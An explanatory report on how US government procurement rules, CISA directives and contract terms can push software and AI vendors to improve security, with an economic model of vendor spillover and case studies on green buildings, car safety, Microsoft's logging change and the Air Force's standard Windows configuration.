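# Using government procurement to raise software security standards for AI and other technology vendors

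## How does a government set security requirements when it buys software?

In government procurement, public bodies buy goods and services from private suppliers. They now do most of their work with software that others wrote, and they have recently begun to buy AI systems too. A government can make security a condition of these purchases. It can refuse products from certain makers, require that software be built in a certain way, or require the vendor to fix flaws within a set number of days. These conditions apply only to companies that want the government's business, and they are effective only to the extent that someone writes them into a contract and checks compliance.

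### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose a parks agency runs a website for booking campsites, and the program behind it has a flaw that lets anyone who types a certain string of characters into the surname box see the names and home addresses of everyone else who has booked. The flaw is a vulnerability. The string is an exploit, as is a script that sends it to thousands of booking sites. When the company that makes the program learns of the flaw, its engineers write a patch, an update that makes the program treat anything entered in the box only as a surname. Installing the patch is called remediation because it removes the flaw. An agency that cannot install the patch yet might filter out suspicious characters before they reach the program. This is called mitigation because it lowers the risk while the flaw remains.

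Each publicly known vulnerability has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, often assigned by the vendor itself. There are too many for any organisation to treat them all as urgent. In *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 order, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which directs the security of civilian federal agencies in the United States, counted more than 160,000 and estimated that attackers had used fewer than 4 percent of them. The order created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list of the flaws that attackers do use. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has attacked with it, and the owner of an affected system has a clear action to take. An attack on a decoy machine counts as evidence, but a researcher's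 demonstration does not, even when the code is public.

The clear action that the last condition requires is usually to install the vendor's update. A flaw therefore tends to enter the catalog, and the government's deadline tends to start, after the vendor has released a fix, so the deadline puts pressure on the customer. The exception is a product that its maker no longer supports, which agencies must take off their networks.

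### One purchase and four places for a condition

The parks agency wants to replace its booking software. Its program office, the staff who will use the software, describes what it needs. A contracting officer, who has authority to commit the government's money, studies the market, publishes a request, compares the answers and signs a contract. Most federal purchasing follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government has been rewriting since 2025. Under Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul*, which covers commercial products, a purchase of up to $9 million uses a request for quotations and a purchase order, and a larger one normally uses a request for proposals. The vendor delivers the software, the agency accepts and pays for it, and some years later the agency renews the contract or lets it lapse.

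Some security requirements determine whether a vendor may sell to the government at all. Congress has barred agencies from contracts that involve products of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, or TikTok, and Part 40 of the *FAR Overhaul* collects these bans in one place. Vendors do much of the checking, since they must disclose any banned product in their offers. The contracting officer and the program office review offers for such products "if needed". If they find one, the contracting officer either buys from another vendor or seeks a waiver, which must be approved in writing before the contract is awarded. The Kaspersky ban extends to components inside other companies' products, so a vendor that does not know what its own software contains could unknowingly fail to disclose a banned component. Certification schemes, such as FedRAMP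 for cloud services and the defence department's CMMC for its contractors, can also require an outside assessment before a vendor may sell.

An agency can also put a condition in the product's description. The parks agency might ask that the program encrypt visitors' addresses, that staff log in with a second factor, and that the vendor supply a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components inside the program. For commercial products, contracting officers are to let the vendor test the product under its existing quality system as far as practical. The agency can refuse a delivery that does not match the description. It would rarely catch the surname-box flaw this way, because a specification describes what a program should do, and a vulnerability is something the program does in addition.

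Agencies can give vendors credit for security when they compare offers. Under the overhauled Part 12, they need to consider little more than technical merit, price and past performance in most commercial purchases. Agency staff score the offers and don't have to use fixed sub-factors, so they need not score security separately. They may use information from outside the government about past performance, so they could mark down a vendor with a history of late patches. The penalty for weak security at this stage is mild because a vendor can make up for it with a lower price.

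The remaining conditions are duties that last for the life of the contract, such as delivering a patch within fourteen days or reporting a break-in. The agency depends heavily on the vendor's word that it is meeting them. When a commercial company hosts the software, CISA expects the company to report its unpatched catalog flaws to the agency, which passes the information on. CISA also scans agencies' systems from the internet, but these scans cannot find flaws that an attacker could reach only with internal access or a password. If the vendor fails in its duty, the contracting officer sends a cure notice, which formally warns the vendor and gives it a chance to fix the problem. After that, the officer can end the contract for cause and must record the termination in a federal database of contractors' conduct. The vendor may appeal. Termination also hurts the buyer, since a parks agency that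 ends the contract for its booking system is left without one.

European Union law draws the same distinctions. The 2014 directive on public procurement has separate rules for bidder eligibility, technical specifications, award criteria and the conditions for performing the contract.

### The American instruments, from statute to clause

An American official who wants to put a security condition in many contracts at once can use several instruments. Those at the top of the table are the hardest to set aside and take the longest to make.

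| Instrument | Who issues it | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | A new act |
| FAR rule | The FAR Council, a group of the main purchasing agencies | A published proposal, public comment and a final rule |
| Class deviation | One agency, for its own purchases | An internal memorandum |
| OMB memorandum | The White House Office of Management and Budget | Another memorandum |
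| CISA directive | CISA, under the homeland security secretary's powers | Another directive |
| Contract clause | The contracting officer and the vendor | Agreement between the two |

Part 12 lists the clauses that belong in a commercial purchase and marks the origin of each. An agency may drop or alter a clause that conflicts with commercial custom, unless the clause implements a statute or an executive order. The clause on banned products and one on basic safeguards for a contractor's own computer systems both come from statute, so an agency cannot drop or alter them. None of the listed clauses covers flaws in the software that the vendor sells.

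The overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) shows how much faster deviations take effect than formal rules. OMB launched the overhaul in May 2025, and the FAR Council began posting model text on a government website. According to the National Law Review, agencies had 30 days to adopt each piece through class deviations, which are authorised departures from the rules. Formal rulemaking began only on 23 June 2026, when the Council issued the first four of twelve planned proposals, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). They include the parts on information technology and security, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the government. Agencies have therefore bought software for more than a year under text that had not gone through public comment. The codified FAR still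 contains the older text, and agencies continue to amend their own versions. The government's personnel office, OPM, did so for commercial purchases in its *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 12* (2026). A separate FAR rule on secure software development, begun years earlier, has stalled.

An Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum instructs the heads of agencies, and a later memorandum can cancel it immediately. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) rescinded a 2022 policy under which agencies had collected attestations, signed statements from vendors that they followed secure development practices. Each agency now decides for itself whether to ask for an attestation or a software bill of materials (SBOM).

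CISA's binding operational directives carry out OMB's policies, and federal law obliges civilian agencies to comply with them. They do not cover national security systems. The newest, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), replaced the 2021 directive in June. It sorts flaws by whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. From 7 December 2026, the parks agency would have three days to fix a flaw in the booking program that met the first three criteria and gave an attacker total control. CISA grants no waivers, but agencies that missed their deadlines under the 2021 directive faced no penalty, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

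The company that makes the booking program is not bound by this order. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that the directive does not apply directly to contractors unless their contract makes it apply, and that CISA has told agencies to review their contracts for changes they may need. If the vendor hosts the program on its own servers, the agency cannot install the patch itself, so meeting its three-day deadline depends on what the vendor has promised to do. Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) predicted that contracting officers would start writing the new deadlines into statements of work.

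New requirements can reach cloud services faster, because certification is a condition of entry. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026) announced that matching rules would become mandatory for certified services on 7 December 2026, about half a year earlier than planned. It also said it would revoke the certification of any service still not following them after 7 March 2027. Even the statutory bans reach vendors indirectly. Congress forbids agencies to buy from or contract with certain companies, and a contract clause then imposes the corresponding duty on the vendor.

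### Buying on the vendor's terms

For more than thirty years, federal law has required agencies to prefer existing commercial products over made-to-order ones, for reasons of price, speed and a wider choice of suppliers. Under Part 12, an agency must buy commercial products when they meet its needs. It takes software under the vendor's customary public licence, provided that the licence is lawful and suits the agency's purpose. It generally may not require technical information about the software that the vendor does not customarily give to the public. An SBOM requirement is hard to reconcile with this rule when the vendor does not publish one, although OMB has told agencies that they may include such a requirement in their contracts. A contracting officer may add clauses beyond the prescribed ones only if the agency issues a deviation or has its own FAR supplement that calls for them.

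Agencies face growing pressure to buy commercial products and services. In *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services* (2026), the Office of Management and Budget complained that more than two-thirds of contract spending in fiscal year 2024 had gone to non-commercial products and services, including over $130 billion for common services such as professional support and information technology. An agency's senior procurement executive must now review and approve any request to buy something non-commercial. Switching a purchase to commercial terms may well cost less, but it also leaves the agency with less say over what the vendor must do about security.

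How much control an agency has over security terms depends on how it buys the software. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, compared the main routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*. In an ordinary commercial purchase, the government can ask for more than other customers get, but the vendor has to agree and often wants to be paid for it. When an agency adds an AI feature to an office software suite it already licenses, changing the terms for that feature means reopening the whole agreement, so the vendor's default terms usually stay in place. An agency that orders from the catalogue of contracts kept by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, gets the terms GSA negotiated. This limits what a single agency can change, but a security term negotiated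 by GSA would apply to every agency that orders from the catalogue.

Two other routes leave more room for negotiation. In a negotiated procurement under Part 15 of the FAR, the agency can bargain over nearly everything, but the process is longer and more laborious, and agencies often avoid it for fast-moving AI purchases. "Other transactions", agreements outside the FAR for research, prototypes and some production, contain whatever terms the two sides agree on. The defence department used them in 2025 for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Vendors can also use this freedom to insert restrictions of their own.

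The maker of the software is often not a party to the contract. FedScoop reported that a significant share of federal IT contracting goes through resellers such as Carahsoft, CDW-G and Iron Bow because many manufacturers have little experience selling to the government. If the parks agency buys its booking program from a reseller and the contract requires a patch within fourteen days, the reseller is responsible for a patch it cannot write. The agency can hold the reseller to its promise, but it has no contractual claim on the maker unless the maker has separately accepted the duty, for example in a licence or through a flowdown, a term that the main contractor must pass on to its suppliers. A maker that sells to the reseller on standard terms has little reason to accept a flowdown.

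Under its OneGov strategy, GSA has begun to negotiate governmentwide deals directly with manufacturers, and in January 2026 it asked industry what value resellers add to the products they sell. Wiley's *GSA Seeks Industry Input On “Value Added” By IT Resellers* (2026) interprets the inquiry as a hint that GSA may limit markups. GSA's stated aim is better value for money, but a direct agreement would also affect security, because the company that signs the contract would be the one that writes the patches.

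## Why would a vendor improve its product for everyone because one customer asked?

A direct contract between the government and a software maker sets what the maker owes the government, but the maker still decides what its other customers get. Supporters of security conditions hope for spillover, where changes a vendor makes for government buyers also reach its other customers. Whether that happens depends on why the product's security was weak and what the vendor gains by keeping the improvement for one customer.

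### Buyers cannot see security

One common explanation for insecure software is that customers cannot tell it from secure software. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrated this in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A market has 100 good used cars, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars come up for sale. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

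Suppose two companies offer the parks agency booking programs that look identical, but only one has paid engineers to look for flaws like the one in the surname box. The agency cannot see that work in a demonstration, so it will pay both companies about the same, even though the careful one has higher costs.

Anderson blamed insecure software on incentives as well as ignorance. Software markets reward the company that arrives first, because users gather around a popular product and find it expensive to leave, so releasing a product early and fixing it later can be rational. Strict security also makes work harder for the outside developers whose programs attract users. Those who could prevent a loss often do not bear it. When customers disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove the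 bank wrong. American banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud.

The used-car story assumes that sellers know what they are selling, but the blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (Financial Cryptography, 2010) argues that sellers of security are as badly informed as buyers. This is partly true of software vendors. Steven Lipner, who created Microsoft's secure development process, accepts that nobody can remove every vulnerability from a large commercial product or even estimate how many remain. But a vendor does know whether it trained its programmers, ran the scanning tools and fixed what they found. In *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, Lipner (2024) proposes that vendors publish these practices in detail so that customers can compare them.

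Unlike a campsite owner, a large buyer can insist on such evidence. The government can refuse to buy without it, audit a few vendors and punish false statements. Lipner expects that a handful of audits would make the other vendors more careful. He also notes that auditors can check a vendor's bug-tracking records to see whether its engineers ran their tests, but only a few specialists can judge whether those were the right tests. Because the government relies mostly on off-the-shelf software, he expects businesses and individuals to benefit as well. Lipner runs SAFECode, an industry body, and prefers this route to making vendors legally liable for flaws.

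### When the vendor complies, and for whom

Copying software costs almost nothing, so a company that fixes its program for the parks agency can send the fix to every private campsite for free. In *Making Attestation Work for Software Security*, Dempsey, Lipner and Lewis (2024) add that companies would rather make one product for all customers than a special one for the government. Both points are sound, but the vendor may be earning money from the difference between versions. Anderson observed that software companies often sell one program at several prices, with some features disabled in the cheapest version.

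A small model shows when each motive wins. It uses five quantities:

- G is the vendor's yearly profit on government sales, before the costs below.
- C is the one-off cost of meeting the government's condition.
- K is the yearly cost of keeping a separate government version, which the vendor must test and patch alongside the ordinary one.
- U is the yearly profit the vendor gives up if it puts the improvement in everyone's version, mostly by no longer selling it as a paid extra.
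- T is the number of years the vendor expects the government business to last.

Compared with leaving the government market, shipping the change to everyone is worth T × (G − U) − C, and a government-only edition is worth T × (G − K) − C. Both options bring in G and cost C, so the vendor ships to everyone when U is smaller than K and builds a government edition when K is smaller. It complies only if G is larger than C/T plus the smaller of U and K.

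The figures in the table are invented. In every case, C is $600,000, K is $150,000 and T is five years. Removing a type of flaw costs the vendor a little each year because the safer program runs more slowly and some other customers complain.

| What the government asks for | G | U | Ship to everyone | Government edition | Vendor's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a type of flaw | $400,000 | $50,000 | +$1,150,000 | +$650,000 | Ship to everyone |
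| Include access logs that the vendor sells as an extra | $400,000 | $300,000 | −$100,000 | +$650,000 | Government edition |
| Remove a type of flaw, for one small agency | $100,000 | $50,000 | −$350,000 | −$850,000 | Leave |

The size of the government's business determines whether a vendor complies. If the vendor gives up that business instead, its private customers don't get the improvement either. Once the business is large enough for the vendor to comply, buying more does not extend the improvement to more customers. A vendor that includes free logs only in its government edition would still do so if the government bought twice as much.

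A vendor that complies with one customer's security requirement is much more likely to give its other customers the repairs it makes to flawed code than the security features it adds. It can usually switch a feature on for one customer at very little expense, so even modest income from selling the feature elsewhere is reason enough to withhold it from others. To keep a repair from other customers, the vendor would have to maintain the flawed code as well, and it would gain almost nothing by doing so.

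The government could rule out the special edition by requiring that the logs come with the ordinary version. In the example, the vendor would then lose $100,000 over five years and leave, unless the government paid at least $20,000 a year more. Agencies can also pool their demand, as the US Air Force did when it bought a secure version of Windows. Two small agencies that set the same condition would bring in $200,000 a year, enough for the vendor to comply and ship the change to everyone. But if they set different conditions and the vendor had to do the work twice, it would leave.

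The model leaves out competitors and reputation and treats U as fixed. If the government published the evidence it collected, private customers could see how secure each product was and might start paying for better security. U would then shrink or turn negative, and more vendors would ship improvements to everyone.

US federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology. That is roughly 2 percent of worldwide spending, which was more than $5 trillion in 2025, although the two totals do not count quite the same things. The federal share may be different for software alone, and it varies enormously between vendors. For a vendor with an average mix of customers, federal business is worth making a cheap change to the product, but probably not an expensive redesign.

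### Green buildings in California

*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) measured this kind of spillover in construction. The study covered Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a points-based certificate from a nonprofit. The rules did not apply to private developers. Cities with these rules were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 of them with 180 others of similar size and with a similar share of Toyota Priuses on the road.

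Private developers registered about 2.1 more LEED projects a year in the cities with a policy, an increase that Simcoe and Toffel put at 30 percent. Registrations also rose 12 percent in 80 neighbouring cities that had no policy, which makes it less likely that local permit offices were simply favouring green projects. The evidence is weaker when each city is compared with itself before and after the policy. In that comparison, the increase was statistically significant in the neighbouring cities, but in the adopting cities it was positive and not significant.

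Simcoe and Toffel think the policies broke a deadlock in which developers were waiting for architects who knew the standard, and architects were waiting for clients who wanted it. About nine more building professionals a year passed the LEED exam in adopting cities, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Government demand for SBOMs might help break a similar deadlock in software, where a vendor can hardly list every component in its product until its own suppliers produce lists too. This reasoning doesn't apply to a company that wants to fix its own code, because it can do that without waiting for anyone.

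Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where the government's share of purchases is small. Federal, state and local governments together paid for 26 percent of maintenance and repair construction in the United States, far above the federal share of IT spending. Developers also benefited from LEED certification because certified buildings get a plaque, often in the lobby, and earn rents 3 to 5 percent higher, according to several studies they cite. Booking software has no similar mark for buyers to look for.

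### Safer cars for the government fleet

Before 1966, American carmakers viewed safety much as Anderson's argument predicts software vendors will view security. Bunch and Kubacki (1978), in *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements*, found that carmakers doubted the public would pay for safer designs and nearly always chose styling over safety when the two conflicted.

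Congress started with the government's own fleet when *Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred federal agencies from buying passenger cars without the safety devices that the General Services Administration (GSA) specified. The law gave manufacturers a year and ninety days after the standards were published to adapt. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, GSA issued 17 standards in June 1965 for the 1967 models it would buy.

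GAO later examined crash records from North Carolina and New York and found 15 to 25 percent fewer deaths and serious injuries in 1966 to 1968 models than in older cars. The government's purchases don't account for all of this reduction, because the 1966 models came out before GSA's standards applied and about 30 states already required front seat belts. In 1966 Congress also created a regulator with power over all new cars. GAO found that the regulator's first standards, for 1968 models, were essentially adaptations of earlier government ones. GSA's conditions thus reached ordinary drivers largely because the regulator required them in all new cars.

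Vendors can also lose interest in government sales. In early 1968 GSA asked for bids on 3,177 sedans. It usually had three or four bidders, but only American Motors responded. *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales* (Walberg, 1968) blamed the cost of federal safety rules combined with a ten-year-old legal limit of $1,500 per car. Comparable cars sold to dealers for more than $1,900. The new rules already covered cars for the general public, so manufacturers could not avoid the cost of safety by refusing the government's order. The price limit had left too little profit on government sales, which is a low G in the model above.

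In 1970 NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, urged GSA to go beyond the legal minimum again, so that the transport department could learn from the government's cars before setting rules for everyone. Something close to this happened with air bags. GSA and the road safety regulator NHTSA bought 5,000 1985-model Ford Tempos with driver air bags. Ford was the only bidder. *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989) also counts 300 for the defence department and 1,500 of the 1987 model, for a total of 6,800. The Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* gives a total of 6,500, apparently because it leaves out the defence department's cars. NHTSA also paid to fit air bags to 539 police cars.

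By the end of March 1989 the air bags had inflated in 167 crashes, none of which caused a severe or critical injury. Two bags went off in parked, empty cars, which led to design changes in both systems. Roberts does not compare these cars with similar ones without air bags, so the figures are better evidence of the bags' reliability than of how many injuries they prevented.

Ford soon offered ordinary buyers driver air bags as an option on the Tempo and the Mercury Topaz, according to Driver's *Saving Face* (1986), an article in an Air Force safety magazine. The government's purchase probably helped Ford to start early by providing a guaranteed order and some 250 million miles of road experience. A federal mandate better explains why the rest of the industry followed. In July 1984 the transport secretary ordered carmakers to fit driver air bags or automatic seat belts to all cars by 1989,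 as Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004) recounts. The government's purchase was still under way that September, when GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) reviewed it. By the time Chrysler made driver air bags standard on six car lines in 1988, according to Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988), the federal deadline was close.

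### Microsoft's security logs

Security logs record who did what in a computer system, and an organisation without them may never learn of a break-in. Until 2023, Microsoft gave some of the most useful logs for its cloud email, including records of access to individual messages, only to customers with its more expensive licences. In June 2023 the State Department, which had those logs, noticed strange entries in them. Intruders whom Microsoft traced to China had forged login tokens and were reading mail at about 25 organisations, including the Commerce Department. A customer on a cheaper licence would not have had the records that revealed the intrusion.

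The breach became public in mid-July. Senator Ron Wyden compared Microsoft's pricing to selling a car and charging extra for seat belts and air bags. About a week after the disclosure, Microsoft announced that it would add many of the premium logs to its standard service at no extra cost and keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90. The change covered commercial customers as well as government ones. In February 2024 CISA announced that federal agencies on every type of licence had the expanded logs.

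Microsoft most likely gave the logs to everyone because the breach had embarrassed it in front of all its customers, a factor that the model above leaves out. Purchasing power does not explain the change well. The government had been a major customer for years while Microsoft charged extra for the logs, and no contract clause forced the change. Microsoft could also have switched the logs on for federal agencies alone at little cost, as the model predicts. Officials did play a part. CISA had been discussing logging with Microsoft for more than a year, and the State Department's discovery showed which records mattered. But CISA was acting as the government's security agency at least as much as a customer, and the breach gave its request more force.

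A year later, CISA and FBI's *Secure by Demand Guide* (2024) advised organisations that buy software to ask for security logs in the basic version. For cloud services, it recommended at least six months of logs at no additional charge, about as long as Microsoft had agreed to keep them. It also advised buyers to ask whether single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many programs, costs extra. The guide is only advice, so buyers still have to get vendors to agree to these terms.

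## What happened when the US Air Force bought a secure version of Windows?

Supporters of security conditions often cite a deal that the US Air Force made with Microsoft in 2004. Nextgov's *Air Force desktop initiative named top cybersecurity success story* (2007) reported that five cybersecurity experts called the deal, together with the federal programme it inspired, the most significant success in federal cybersecurity to date. Two of the five were John Gilligan, who had negotiated the deal as the Air Force's chief information officer, and Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who became the deal's main advocate. The Air Force started patching its computers much faster, but it is harder to say how much of that came from the contract.

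### Thousands of ways to set up a computer

Every year the National Security Agency (NSA) tested the armed services' networks by trying to break into them. In Nextgov's *Misconfigured software poses significant security challenges* (2011), Gilligan recalled that this took 30 or 45 seconds, depending on the service. He asked the NSA's lead analyst for advice and learned that misconfigured software accounted for about 80 percent of the weaknesses behind the attacks the agency had to clean up.

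Bad settings can make a program insecure even if its code has no flaws. Windows has thousands of settings, such as how long a password must be and whether ordinary users may install programs. If a clerk at the parks agency can install anything, so can a virus in an email attachment that the clerk opens. Changing that one setting stops many such viruses without a patch. Clint Kreitner, head of the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, told SC Media that Microsoft and other vendors usually shipped their products with the security settings off.

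Patching was the Air Force's other problem. Its commands bought software through as many as 38 contracts and each base set up its own machines, so there were thousands of different configurations. In most places, technicians installed updates one computer at a time. Gilligan told Lopez in *New agreement will strengthen network security* that this usually took months. The Air Force was spending more on patching and repairs than on the software.

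### Energy and Oracle go first

The Energy Department had already tried making secure settings a condition of purchase. In September 2003 its chief information officer, Karen Evans, combined the department's Oracle database licences in one contract, as Route Fifty's *Energy and Oracle negotiate a license with security benchmarks* (2003) describes. Oracle agreed to deliver the database with the settings in a 50-page benchmark that government and corporate users had developed through the Center for Internet Security. It also agreed to test patches for Energy against the benchmark and to share internal information about vulnerabilities it was tracking. Oracle promised to deliver patches quickly and without causing new problems, according to eWeek's *Security* (2003).

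Evans said the department paid nothing extra. An Oracle executive said the size of the deal made the custom work worthwhile, although the first phase was worth only $5 million. Choosing different settings costs a vendor much less than rewriting its code, so a fairly small customer can get the settings it wants.

Oracle also offered the configuration to other customers, but other agencies did not necessarily ask for similar terms. Microsoft won a Department of Homeland Security contract at around the same time that had no such security provisions, according to eWeek's *Feds Muscling Greater Security Out of Tech Firms*. Bob Lentz, a Defense Department security official, warned in Nextgov's *DOE pioneers strategy for secure software* (2003) that benchmarks were of little use to administrators without training. No one seems to have published a measurement of whether Energy's databases became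 safer.

### What Microsoft agreed to

Gilligan began talks with Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, in the summer of 2003. The next year they agreed on two contracts worth $509 million in all, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft pact with Air Force could be model for DOD*. The software contract replaced the 38 older ones, and the support contract replaced seven, or nine by SC Media's count. Dell supplied the licences.

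Microsoft had resisted the idea at first. Alan Paller told the Senate in 2009 that dozens of customers had asked for more secure configurations, and that Microsoft had either refused or wanted large consulting fees (Paller 2009, *Cyber Security*). In 2010, he testified that industry associations had fought government-specified configurations since 2002 (Paller 2010, *Testimony of Alan Paller*). The president of one had told him over lunch that the configurations were the right thing to do, "but if I support it, Microsoft will kill me." Paller credits the Air Force's money with changing Microsoft's position.

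The NSA, Microsoft and several government bodies chose the settings for the Air Force's version of Windows. These settings included longer passwords that expired every 60 days, administrator passwords that differed from users' own, and no administrative rights for ordinary users. The Air Force then spent two years testing its programs against the settings and rewrote some that it had developed itself. PC makers such as HP and Dell installed the configuration before delivery. Microsoft tested each new security patch on that configuration before releasing it, so the Air Force no longer had to check the patch against thousands of different set-ups and could send it to all its computers from a central point. Under a policy called "comply or do not connect", a computer without the required settings would lose access to the network.

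The original plan had three or four configurations, but by 2006 the Air Force was installing one Standard Desktop Configuration on its Windows computers. Many descriptions of the deal give a figure of more than 600 settings, which fits the later federal version's 674.

Microsoft objected to the claim that it had made a special version of Windows for the Air Force. Schneier's *Secure Version of Windows Created for the U.S. Air Force* includes a letter from Roger Grimes, a Microsoft security architect, who wrote that the Air Force used the same product as everyone else and that Microsoft had helped it choose settings, as it would for any company that hired it. Adegbite (2009), in *IRL*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, pointed out that the guides behind the settings were public. These statements are compatible with Paller's account, since the Air Force was paying Microsoft for support.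 But they mean that the "secure version" contained every vulnerability in the ordinary one. The locked settings only mitigated those flaws, and removing them still required patches.

### Who counted the 57 days

The rollout came well after the contract. Lopez (2006), in *Standard Desktop Configuration keeps AFMC ahead of "bad guys"*, reported that the Air Force would begin installing the configuration across the service by July 2006 and finish its unclassified network by the end of that year. *Air Force Progress in Implementing Standard Desktop Configurations* (Heitkamp, 2007) shows the configuration on more than 425,000 of 510,198 computers in April 2007, which is 83 percent. The slides give 92 percent, apparently because they leave out more than 50,000 computers for which the Air Force had approved exceptions.

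Accounts of the deal usually say that it cut the time to install a patch from 57 days to 72 hours. Paller got these numbers from Lieutenant General Michael Peterson, Gilligan's successor. But Peterson told a newspaper, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Every Second Counts*, that the time fell from 57 days to a day and a half. Some accounts say patching took more than 100 days before the deal, which would fit Gilligan's "months" in 2004.

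All these figures seem to come from the Air Force's own leadership. The Air Force does not appear to have published how it calculated them, for example whether it measured the time until most computers had the patch or until all of them did. It also had no comparison group, such as a set of bases that kept their old configurations for a while. Still, a fall from weeks to days is far too large to be explained by the counting method, and one would expect such a fall when an organisation stops sending technicians to half a million machines.

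The accounts also disagree about money, partly because several different savings came to roughly $100 million:

| Saving | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software, by merging the contracts | $100 million over six years | Air Force forecast in 2004 |
| PCs, by buying in bulk each quarter | $95 million from 2003 to May 2007 | Air Force estimate |
| System administration and patch testing | Over $100 million a year | Peterson's statement to Paller |

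The savings on PCs came from a separate purchasing programme that began before the Microsoft deal. The yearly saving is plausible. About 50,000 people maintained the Air Force's networks and computers, so it amounts to some $2,000 for each of them, and a small cut in that workforce would be enough to achieve it. The saving would also roughly equal what the Air Force paid Microsoft each year. But Peterson was describing his own programme, and no published accounts exist to check his claim against.

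The evidence on break-ins is even weaker. Paller told the Senate in 2010 that the configuration protected the Air Force from most infections by the most persistent state-backed attackers, but he gave no data. He also did not say whether the NSA's testers, whose earlier tests had prompted the project, took longer to break in afterwards.

### Every agency gets the settings

In March 2007 OMB, where Karen Evans now ran the office for electronic government, ordered all agencies to adopt a standard configuration for Windows XP and Vista by February 2008. The standards institute NIST based this Federal Desktop Core Configuration (FDCC) on the Air Force's settings, and dropped 40 settings from the trial version after agencies had trouble with them. The FDCC applied to about 3.7 million computers at the 24 major agencies, according to the main audit of the programme, GAO's *Agencies Need to Implement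 Federal Desktop Core Configuration Requirements* (2010).

Most of the order concerned computers that agencies already owned. Under the purchasing part, agencies were to write the settings into new technology contracts and have vendors certify that their products worked with those settings. This could have improved software from many companies besides Microsoft. The Air Force had found that more than 75 percent of its compatibility problems came from programs that needed administrative rights to run or that wrote to protected parts of Windows. Fixing such a program means changing its code, so other customers would probably have received the improvement too.

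GAO checked how far the agencies had got by September 2009, more than a year and a half after the deadline.

| What OMB required | Agencies that had done it, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Write a plan covering all seven required actions | 11 |
| Apply every setting to every covered computer | 0 |
| Document all deviations from the settings | 19 |
| Have a senior official approve deviations | 16 had a policy for this |
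| Install an approved tool to scan for compliance | 15 |
| Put the settings into contracts | 8, and 3 in part |

Eleven agencies had finished installing a reduced set of settings they had chosen, and another eleven were still installing theirs. GAO could not tell how much progress the other two had made. Some agencies deviated from up to a fifth of the settings, and 21 had relaxed the one that required government-approved encryption. The agencies without contract language included the Energy Department, which had made the Oracle deal, and the Defense Department, which includes the Air Force.

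Paller blamed other agencies' failure to copy the Air Force on a lack of urgency, competence and leadership. GAO's findings suggest that the task was also harder than he acknowledged. The settings broke custom programs, interfered with network printing and blocked legitimate websites. Older systems would have needed new software. OMB asked agencies for plans about three months before the settings existed and seldom commented on the plans. Only one approved scanning tool was ready in time for the first compliance reports. OMB considered a computer fully compliant only if it had every setting, but several agencies thought 85 to 95 percent was enough. The Air Force had spent two years on compatibility testing alone and still needed exceptions for a tenth of its computers.

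Agencies mostly checked their own compliance, and their reports sometimes understated and sometimes overstated it. When the General Services Administration scanned computers at three agencies, it found more of the policy in place than they had reported. The Interior Department's inspector general found that the department's computers complied with 68 percent of the settings on average and that its bureaus had 323 deviations nobody had documented and approved as required.

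Ten agencies credited the FDCC with better security or more awareness of it, and officials at two said it had protected their computers from recent malicious software. One agency expected to save $10 million to $15 million a year on electricity, because the settings also controlled power use. But neither OMB nor the agencies had measured the programme's effect on security or costs, although those were its two goals. GAO recommended that OMB develop ways to measure both.

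Schneier wanted Microsoft to offer the configuration to everyone, and anyone could download it. Grimes described the agencies as having tested the settings for the rest of the world. But Microsoft did not make them the standard for all customers, most of whom had no technicians to fix the programs the settings would break. In the model from the last section, the settings are a cheap government edition (a low K) that would annoy ordinary customers (a high U), so spillover was limited to those who chose to install them.

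### Settings, central management or the contract?

Peterson attributed the faster patching to standard configurations and remote installation. Grimes mostly credited better tools for managing computers centrally, and wrote that the new settings "certainly didn't hurt." The two explanations are compatible, because remote installation works best when the machines are alike.

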